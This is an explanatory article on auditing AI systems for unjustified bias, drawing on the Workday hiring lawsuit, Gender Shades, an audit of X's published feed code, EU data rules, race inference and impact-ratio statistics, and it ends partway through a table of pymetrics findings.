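# Auditing AI systems for unjustified bias and unnecessary harm

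## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria, with a report to someone who can act on the result. Auditors examine software that ranks job applicants, scores benefit claims or recognises faces. Many look for bias, meaning that a system treats groups of people differently without good reason. Some companies audit their own products and some hire a firm to do it. Journalists and academics also carry out audits, and a company may first learn of one from a newspaper.

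Hiring software illustrates the need for audits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening tools from Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, and was rejected every time. According to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that software rather than a person did the screening. Mobley sued in February 2023. Workday replied, in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers keep full control of hiring.

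Mobley's own record can't settle who is right, because rejection is the normal result. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every thirteen applications. Settling the dispute requires finding out whether comparable applicants from other groups did better, and whether the software caused the difference.

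That is hard to establish even with a court's power to demand records. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises filings of November 10, 2026, in which Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data exchanged contain no ages. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both groups of employers, whatever the software did. No court has ruled on any of this, and the next hearing is on March 9, 2027.

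### The parts of an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Applied to the hiring case, the definition has seven parts. An *auditor* examines an *object*, for example the Workday feature that compares a résumé with a job posting, as one employer has set it up. The object belongs to an *audited party*, which might be the vendor, the employer or both. The auditor assesses the object against *criteria*, gathers *evidence* such as logs of scores and outcomes, and writes a *report* for *someone who can act*, such as an employer who can switch the feature off, a vendor who can rebuild it, a regulator or a judge.

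Most weak audits are weak because of their criteria. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) require criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. "The tool must be fair" is too vague for this, so an audit might instead require that the tool advance women at no less than four-fifths of the rate at which it advances men. The ratio of the two rates is called an impact ratio. An auditor can check such a criterion precisely, though it may still be the wrong one to use.

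People use the word "audit" loosely, so a buyer who asks for one may get something else. A *model evaluation* measures some property of a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking the companies that build the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any such measurement and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit may use both, but its purpose is to give other people grounds for relying on the result. A team that reports how often its model agrees with recruiters has done an evaluation. For this to become an audit, the team must also compare that number with a standard, and someone independent of the builders must vouch for the conclusion.

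According to Lam and colleagues, an *impact assessment* is open-ended, usually done inside the organisation, and produces something like a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit must end in a determination such as pass or fail. *Certification* is the issuing of a certificate, normally based on an audit, though *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of European rules, counts certification as a type of audit. *Monitoring* continues after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system, and they want each finding to come with the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

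### Who audits, and what each can see and say

In a **first-party audit**, an organisation audits itself. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that employees can inspect training data and intermediate models that companies keep from outsiders as trade secrets, and can do so before launch, while the company can still abandon the product. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental hiring model that had learned from a decade of the company's own hiring, which favoured men, and marked down CVs that mentioned all-women colleges, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. The public heard about this in 2018, but companies rarely disclose what their internal auditors find or whether anyone acted on it, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit AI systems.

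A **second-party audit** comes from a contractor or customer with a stake in the result. The survey describes two, both of firms that sell candidate screening. Pymetrics hired academics who read its code, fed it deliberately biased data and published their method and results. Other researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics was advertising this as a "third-party audit" even though it had paid for the audit and its own employees had co-written it. HireVue hired a consultancy, ORCAA, that worked from documents and interviews. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the survey's authors, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?* that such agreements are close to universal in contract work. Anyone relying on a contractor's audit therefore needs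 to know who decided what to publish.

A **third-party audit** comes from an outsider with no stake. Journalists at ProPublica, for instance, showed that a score meant to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Outsiders can speak freely, but they generally have the least access, often seeing only a system's inputs and outputs. Birhane and colleagues note that companies may also retaliate against them or attack their methods.

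The literature disagrees on how to classify an outside firm that is paid for an audit. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal". Lam and colleagues consider a fee from the audited company compatible with independence if there are rigorous safeguards, as in financial auditing. They write from BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits. But a fee gives the auditor a financial stake, and the client usually decides whom to hire next time, so it seems safer to treat a paid audit as second-party until the safeguards are disclosed. The same caution applies to an expert in a lawsuit, who may see confidential data that no journalist could get but works for one side.

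### Model, system and organisation

An auditor can test a résumé-scoring model by running thousands of résumés through it. Even if this audit of the *model* finds that equally qualified men and women get nearly equal scores, the employer's hiring could still be badly skewed. If recruiters open only the top twenty applications, a tiny gap in scores can become a large gap in interviews. An audit of the *deployed system* also covers what recruiters see on their screens and the decisions that follow.

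Much of Workday's defence concerns this gap between score and decision, since the company says recruiters reject applicants, not its software. The court found it plausible that employers had handed part of that job to Workday. It allowed the claim that Workday acted as their "agent", according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). A model audit can't settle whether they did. That requires the employers' records, because employers configure the features differently.

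Auditors nonetheless tend to examine only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count that found over 57 percent of the measures proposed for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3 percent to the full system. The paper also criticises an audit of skin-cancer software that reported findings about "systems" based only on model-level accuracy figures.

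An audit of an *organisation* examines its procedures: who tests the product, how often, who reads the results and who may stop a release. Workday, for example, says it rigorously tests its tools to confirm they do not harm protected groups. An auditor would ask for those tests, their dates, and an example of something the company changed because of one. Lam and colleagues prefer this indirect checking, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. This is a reasonable concern, but an auditor who only reviews the client's tests will miss whatever the client chose not to test. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping.

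### What "bias" means

Arguments about AI bias often mix up three meanings of "bias". In statistics, it means *systematic error*, such as a model always predicting job performance too low for one group. In everyday reporting, it often means a *disparity*, a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups. In a bias audit, it means an *unjustified disparity*, one that no legitimate purpose explains or that the organisation could reduce while still achieving its legitimate purpose.

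An invented example shows the difference. A tool considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a warehouse job and advances 300 men and 200 women, which is a disparity. Suppose 600 of the men and 400 of the women hold a forklift licence, and the tool advances exactly half the licence-holders of each sex and nobody else. The licence then accounts for the whole disparity. This is a plausible justification if the job involves driving a forklift. Otherwise, the tool is excluding women for no reason, even though it applies its rule without error.

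Equal totals can also hide bias. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another. The two biases cancel in the overall figures, but individuals still face different rules. An accurate model can be biased too. Mobley's fellow plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. A model trained that way could predict very accurately whom an employer would have hired, while reproducing the employer's prejudices.

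The legal vocabulary is short:

- A **protected group** is a group that anti-discrimination law covers, defined by a trait such as race, sex, age or disability.
- A **proxy** is a variable that stands in for another. Mobley's complaint, as Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit* sets it out, names three possible ones: a historically Black college for race, graduation year for age, and personality-test answers for mental disability.
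- **Disparate treatment** is treating a person differently because of membership in a protected group.
- **Disparate impact**, in US law, is a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group. Lawyers also call it adverse impact.

The judge in Mobley's case rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim go ahead. So even if Workday's tools ignore race and age, as the company says, they could still have a disparate impact. A college degree, for example, is a job qualification that can also be a proxy for group membership. Computer scientists sometimes draw the line between unequal treatment and unequal impact differently. Ferrara counts a model's indirect reliance on group membership through proxies as unequal treatment, regardless of intent.

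### What harm it does

The harm in a hiring case is a *lost opportunity*, as it is when someone is unfairly refused a loan or a flat. A system can also give some people *worse service or more errors*, as when speech recognition repeatedly fails on one accent. It can also *demean* people without denying them anything. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for 2,184 racially associated names in 2013 and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record were far more likely to appear beside Black-sounding names. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) gives two possible explanations, deliberate targeting and the clicking habits of earlier users. Sweeney could not distinguish between them from her searches, but in either case the advertisements demeaned the people whose names brought them up.

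Any useful system does some harm. A hiring tool, for example, has to turn people down. Harm is *unnecessary* when a feasible alternative would avoid it and serve the system's purpose equally well. An auditor has to look for such an alternative before calling a harm unnecessary.

### From paired applicants to Gender Shades

Social scientists have used Sweeney's method since the 1950s, testing for discrimination by sending out people or applications that differ in one respect. For example, a Black tester and a white tester with the same income ask about the same flat, and the researchers compare the answers. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) traces the algorithm audit to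 these experiments. In such an audit, the auditor queries a system repeatedly and draws conclusions from its output.

The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin type, and ran them through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces by gender. Each product was right at least 87 percent of the time overall, but these averages hid a large difference between groups. The worst error rate was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru found this using only the access that any customer had.

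Those products are long obsolete, and the audit now matters mainly for what followed. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, all three companies had released new versions, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, got 31.4 and 22.5 percent of those faces wrong. This suggests that publicly naming companies pushes them to improve, though Amazon's and Kairos's progress is unknown because there are no earlier results to compare. Birhane and colleagues reviewed several hundred audits and found that results like this are fairly uncommon. In 2020, Raji and colleagues at Google argued that companies should also audit their own products before launch, because outside audits usually come after a product has already hurt people.

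### The order of work

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into discovering the harm, identifying the standard, analysing performance and communicating the result. For a bias audit, the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Name the system, the people it affects and the suspected harm, and write down the criteria before seeing any results.
2. Get access to the system, its records and the people who use it.
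3. Measure outcomes and errors for each group in real decisions.
4. Send the system matched inputs that differ only in a group signal, such as a name.
5. Judge whether a legitimate purpose explains each disparity or harm, and look for an alternative that would reduce it.
6. Check whether the facts, data and reasons behind the rule or model still hold.
7. Report to someone who can act, and state which changes to the system would require a new audit.

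## Setting the scope and getting access to the system

A request to "check Workday's hiring software for bias" is too broad to act on, because employers set the software up differently and hire for different jobs. The auditor first has to choose which decision to examine, such as whether an applicant's file reaches a recruiter, and which version of the software, meaning the model and settings in use between stated dates.

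The *population* is easy to get wrong. If an online questionnaire doesn't work with screen readers, some blind applicants will give up before submitting it, and an audit of submitted applications will miss them. The auditor also has to choose a *step in the chain* of software and people, since a disparity can arise at any of them. In hiring, for example, one program might extract the text of a résumé, a model scores it, a screen sorts the scores, and a recruiter opens some of the files.

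Complaints help with all of these choices. Some of the rejections in Mobley's case came within hours, so an auditor might start with what the software does before a recruiter looks at an application. Complaints can't show how common a problem is, though, because most rejected applicants never learn whether software rejected them.

Recording what the audit leaves out is just as important. According to Davis and colleagues, the academics who audited pymetrics looked at only one product because they couldn't get access to the company's other tools. Readers who know this won't assume the result applies to everything pymetrics sells.

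### A procedure in five stages

The usual starting point is the procedure for first-party audits that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020. Every stage produces documents, so someone can later reconstruct who decided what. Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented clients, one that wants software to screen reports of child abuse and one that wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles.

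1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the product is for, whom it could hurt and which of the company's declared principles apply. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and barely touch the system itself.
2. **Mapping.** They work out who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of ways the product could fail, a technique from aerospace engineering. A false alarm from the abuse software could break up a family that might have recovered, and a miss could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could fail autistic customers, or people from cultures where one doesn't smile for a formal picture.
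3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the records of development, including a *model card*, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a *datasheet*, which describes how someone collected the data. The photo booth's datasheet shows that about 78 percent of the training faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** They try inputs chosen from the list of failures, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
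5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth can go ahead after training on more varied faces, with the smile trigger switched off by default. The abuse software may have to be cancelled.

This is a sensible order of work, but it leaves big gaps. Raji and colleagues do not cover how to decide which systems need an audit, and they ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups has to be without answering. The criteria come from the company's own principles, which are often vague.

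### Letting affected people set the standard

Raji and colleagues wanted members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review. Participatory auditing goes further by letting the people affected by a system set the standards for judging it. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, tried this on search engines. In three workshops in late 2025, 21 people searched a copy of Wikipedia using two ranking methods, an older keyword-matching method and a neural network that responds to the meaning of a query. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword method scored 0.09 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and the neural network scored 1.

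Besides rating the results, participants described how a ranking might distort what people know or how they see a social group. They also asked to see the documents being searched, the ranking logic and some way to challenge a result. A relevance score would not capture these concerns or requests. But participants did not notice that the researchers had tampered with one ranking. The researchers attribute this to the neural ranker seeming competent, which made participants less suspicious.

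The workshops were small, and the researchers recruited participants on a university campus from people already interested in the subject. Most participants were under 35. An audit of benefit software would need to recruit claimants, including some whom the software had turned down. Still, the result suggests a division of labour in which affected people name the harms and say what outcome they would accept, specialists run the tests, and both groups discuss the findings. Relying on users alone to detect problems seems unwise, especially when a system's output is fluent.

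### Why testing one part is not enough

Ideas about how much of the system an audit should cover have also changed since 2020. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues count two failures of integration among the main causes: Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. Aviation has long had dedicated audits of how parts work together. In August 2026, the researchers published a review of whether AI has anything similar. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, of which about a third concerned healthcare and an eighth hiring.

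Faults between parts can arise in three places, as hospital software shows. Inside one system, transferring a patient's record to a diagnostic model may garble the record's format. Between a system and its surroundings, doctors may misuse the model's advice when they decide whom to treat first. Between two AI systems, a fault may arise when a commercial language model summarises a patient's record for another model that predicts risk.

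A system can fail even when each part passes its own test. Suppose the summaries are accurate on average but tend to omit symptoms that patients reported through an interpreter. The risk model works well on full records, which its developer used to test it. When it uses the summaries instead, it will underestimate the danger to patients who don't speak the doctor's language, and neither developer will see this in its own results.

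The review's evidence for the problem is stronger than its evidence for any solution. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an auditing method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5 percent refer to an established standard. Only about a quarter discuss involving outside vendors, although vendors often have the missing information. Audits of general-purpose models usually examined either the model or its use, and rarely traced a fault from one to the other. The search ended in November 2024, so some of this may have improved since.

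### What each kind of access can establish

Auditors can examine only as much of the chain as their access allows. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list trade secrets, security and privacy as reasons for companies to limit access, and add that auditors are also constrained by their budget and expertise. They argue that every auditor should get at least *black-box* access, the ability to send a system chosen inputs and see its outputs. This access doesn't expose the company's code, it works on any type of model, and the auditor can be sure that the output came from the system.

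*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. *White-box* access lets them inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and the company's own test results, which helps auditors decide what to test. Its disagreement with Cen and Alur is smaller than the titles suggest, since they accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

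| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as search results or advertisements | That a biased or demeaning result appeared for the people and dates sampled | How often it happens overall, or why |
| Test accounts | How the live service treats invented users who differ in a chosen way | How it treats real users with long histories, or which component is responsible |
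| Query access | How a model responds to chosen inputs, including cases that have not yet arisen | What staff do with the output, or what the developer intended |
| Decision logs | What happened to real people, including any decisions that staff overrode | Why it happened, or anything the organisation did not record |
| Code | Which rules exist and what information they use | The settings in use, or whether this is the code that runs |
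| Weights, the numbers a model has learned | How the model responds to close internal inspection, stronger attacks and retraining | How people use the output; even experts often can't read a clear rule from the numbers |
| Staff interviews | The purpose, the known problems and who can stop a release | Whether the system behaves as staff believe |

For a bias audit of hiring software, decision logs and query access together are probably more useful than the weights. The auditor can use the logs to check whether one group did worse, and queries to help find out whether the model caused it. Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much further access is needed by treating the audit as a statistical test. The parties first agree on a presumption, for example that the tool treats men and women alike, and on how often they would tolerate a false alarm or a missed problem. The auditor can then work out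 what evidence the test requires. The report should state what access the auditor had, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend, because a finding of no bias means little without that information.

### Partial access to code: the case of X

The 2020 procedure assumes that engineers will answer the auditors' questions. An outsider may get some code and nothing else, as happened with X, formerly Twitter. X published much of the software behind its "For You" feed in 2023 and a major update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated version. Audits of source code are rare. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code.

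The release runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read from the beginning. Bekavac and Mayer instead started from the finished feed and traced each decision backwards to the models and data behind it. They first checked that the current product actually uses a component, and then put it in one of four classes:

- **Fully inspectable:** the code contains both the rule and its numbers, as with the removal of posts older than 48 hours.
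- **Dependent on settings:** the rule is visible, but X sets the numbers elsewhere. The code multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, for example, but X can override that figure.
- **Interface only:** the code calls an outside model or service that X did not publish.
- **Opaque:** the code contains only a name.

Auditors of X's published code recorded 13 dead ends, where tracing the system led outside that code. These included the most consequential parts of the system. X did not publish the model that predicts whether a user will like, reply to or repost something. The code combines these predictions using 30 weights, but all are set to zero in the release, so outsiders can't tell which behaviour X rewards. X's language model, Grok, can label posts as spam or low quality, but its instructions and the definitions of the labels are missing. An auditor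 therefore can't check whether the labels affect some speakers more than others.

The code shows some of how X treats the blue checkmark, which users can buy. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of checkmarked authors' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status and could be using it to rank a post higher or lower. To find out, an auditor would need X to score matching posts with the status switched on and off.

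Bekavac and Mayer had to check which code was still in use, because X had left old code in the release, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist there. Without the check, they would have counted these references as dead ends and might have accused X of practices it had abandoned. Even with the check, outsiders can't confirm that X runs the published code. The audit mainly produced a precise list of what to ask for next.

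### Outside researchers and the Digital Services Act

Researchers can make some of these requests to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. This route matters more now that the platforms have closed their own research tools. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

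Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are about 25 of these, and the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to data. One covers data that is already public. The other covers internal data and requires a national regulator to vet the researcher first. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests and disclose any funding. The law also requires yearly risk assessments and outside audits, which Scott and Jahangir (2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*) have made searchable.

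Both routes are for studying "systemic risks", which include discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. A researcher could plausibly use them to study who sees job advertisements on LinkedIn, a platform the Commission has designated. They do not apply to Workday, which sells software to employers and is not a designated platform.

The Act also does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only predefined, aggregated figures. These figures could hide the differences a bias audit looks for. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the Act does not mention source code either, though it does not rule it out. The Commission has begun enforcing the Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

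### When nobody recorded race or sex

An auditor with full access to a system may still find no record of which group each person belongs to. US lenders, for instance, generally may not ask applicants about their race, except on mortgage applications. New York City's hiring law has its own rules on the data an auditor may use. Elsewhere, an auditor has three main options.

The simplest way to get demographic labels is to ask people. They know their own identity best, but some won't answer, and those who decline may differ from the rest. If applicants who expect discrimination keep quiet, and the tool rejects them most often, the gap measured among those who answered will be smaller than the real one. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an audit with missing labels may be unable to show who was harmed or whether a repair worked. It recommends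 comparing the effect of the missing labels with how much results vary between ordinary runs of the same audit.

A *trusted third party* can instead hold the demographic records, match them to the company's decisions and return only group totals, so the company never sees anyone's race. But the matching introduces errors. People who have moved house or changed their name are harder to match, and if they drop out, the totals underrepresent them. The third party's records may also be old or incomplete.

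The auditor can also infer group membership. The standard US method combines surname and address. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 of the state's Black residents and 1 in every 1,000 of its white residents. The odds are then three to one, so the method gives a 75 percent probability that the applicant is Black. An auditor who needs a single label will pick "Black" and be wrong in a quarter of such cases.

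Errors like this can make a real gap look smaller. Take 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, of whom a tool selects 300 and 200. The true selection rates are 30 and 20 percent, a gap of 10 points, and the impact ratio is 0.67. Now suppose the method labels 75 percent of each group correctly, and its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets selected:

| Label | Who is in the group | Selected | Selection rate |
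|---|---|---|---|
| "White" | 750 white, 250 Black | 225 + 50 = 275 | 27.5% |
| "Black" | 750 Black, 250 white | 150 + 75 = 225 | 22.5% |

The measured gap is only 5 points and the impact ratio is 0.82, so a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths criterion now passes, although nobody's treatment has changed. If the two groups are the same size and the accuracy *a* is the same for both, the measured gap is (2*a* − 1) times the true gap. Even at 90 percent accuracy, the measured gap is a fifth smaller than the true one.

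Errors in inferring race are less regular in practice. For *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) added first names to the inference and compared its labels with the self-reported race of about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74 percent had reported that they were Black. It correctly labelled a smaller share of all Black voters, because it labelled almost a third of them white.

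Xin and colleagues then looked at car insurance. Based on the race voters reported, Black drivers faced average premiums $2.66 a month higher than white drivers. Misclassification alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71, much as in the example above. But the gap measured with inferred race was $3.42, larger than the true one. The method uses address to infer race, and insurance prices also depend on address, so its errors were related to the premiums being studied. This data set probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers gave each person the average premium for their postcode, age and sex. Still, the direction of the error is hard to know in advance. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) cites research on Uber users in which inferred race produced errors in both directions.

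Inferring race more accurately helps only partly. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reports an adjustment that cut the average error in Florida from 10 to 4 percent, but even a smaller error can distort the measured gap between groups if it is related to the outcome. An auditor who has to infer race should check the labels against a sample of people who have stated theirs, and report a range of possible gaps instead of one figure.

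### What EU law allows

In the EU, privacy law gives special protection to data on matters such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The law can therefore forbid a company to collect the data it needs to check for discrimination. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools. Providers are those who develop a system or put it on the market.

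The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the exception by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The change has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Organisations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, may now rely on the exception too, as may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a system, such as software that scores applications for public permits. An employer can therefore rely on the exception to examine how it uses a vendor's tool.

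The use of sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, where the Commission had proposed only "necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Outside the provisions for high-risk providers, the bias must also be of a kind likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that an organisation must meet all of these conditions. Because the data must be deleted, an auditor who returns a year later to check whether the bias persists may have to collect it again.

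Inferring ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid these rules. Bekavac and Mayer consider that X comes close to handling protected data just by having Grok guess the political leaning of posts. Article 4a permits bias checks but doesn't require them, so a company that doesn't want to know about bias can still choose not to collect the data. The article applies to providers and deployers, so a journalist or academic working without the company's cooperation will need another legal basis for using such data.

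## Measuring disparities in real decisions

The simplest measure of disparity compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome. An auditor can calculate it from decision logs and a record or estimate of each person's group. It is quick because the auditor does not have to judge who deserved that outcome, but the figures are easy to misread.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, such as reaching a recruiter. With more than two groups, the impact ratio compares each rate with the highest:

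impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the most selected group's selection rate

The usual US threshold for this ratio is 0.8, known as the *four-fifths rule*. It comes from federal guidelines of 1978, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to rescind in December 2026, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Auditors still use the ratio, and New York City's law requires it. For scoring tools, the law's version of the ratio uses the share of each group scoring above the median.

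The impact ratio depends heavily on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. Suppose a benefits office renews 98 percent of one group's claims and 96 percent of another's. The ratio is 0.98, which is close to parity, yet the office refuses the second group twice as often. When few people succeed, the ratio can make a small difference look large. Selection rates of 2 and 1.5 percent give a ratio of 0.75, which fails the rule even though the difference is five people in every thousand. An auditor should therefore always report both rates beside the ratio.

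### Telling a disparity from luck

An employer who hires a handful of people will produce gaps between groups by luck alone. The usual check is the *two-sample z-test*, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the gap that luck would typically produce if both groups had the same chance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups have the same chance of selection, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in 20. By convention, statisticians call a gap that large *significant*.

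The ratio and the test can disagree, as two invented employers show:

| | First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio | z | 95 percent range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.33 to 1.47 |
| Large employer | 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its 15-point gap is about what chance would produce with so few applicants. Selecting one more person from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.80. The data don't show that the employer is fair, though, because they are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for the second group to a preference for it. With about 84 applicants in each group, the difference between the same two rates would have been statistically significant.

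The large employer passes the rule, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain its gap. If it had selected both groups at the higher rate, 300 more people would have gone through. Whether that matters depends on a judgement about the gap's size and consequences. A larger z doesn't help with that judgement, because z grows with the number of applicants even when the gap stays the same.

The federal guidelines provided for both situations. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A gap that fails the rule may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't significant. The guidelines also covered employers who discourage a group from applying, a practice that selection rates don't capture.

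### How pooling hides a disparity

A vendor usually holds data from many jobs, and adding them together can make disparities vanish:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 for Y |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 for X |
| Both jobs | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.0 |

The two groups have equal selection rates when the jobs are pooled, but the tool fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin in each job. A member of group Y who wants job A gains nothing from the tool's preference for group Y in job B.

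Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose job C accepts 80 percent of its applicants and job D accepts 20 percent, regardless of group. If 90 members of group X apply for C and 10 for D, while 10 members of group Y apply for C and 90 for D, then 74 of the 100 applicants from X are accepted and 26 of the 100 from Y, a ratio of 0.35. The selection tool has treated the groups alike, so the auditor should look at why they apply for different jobs, and perhaps at who sees the advertisements.

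### Four million applications through one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found the first kind of pooling error in real data. They obtained records from pymetrics, the candidate-screening firm whose paid audit drew an open letter of protest. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the contract, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but not veto their findings.

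Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58 percent of applicants for a position. "Selected" here means "recommended". The researchers did not know whom employers hired, though they consider it very likely that employers rejected people the software had not recommended.

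With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics had reached the same reassuring result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
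|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

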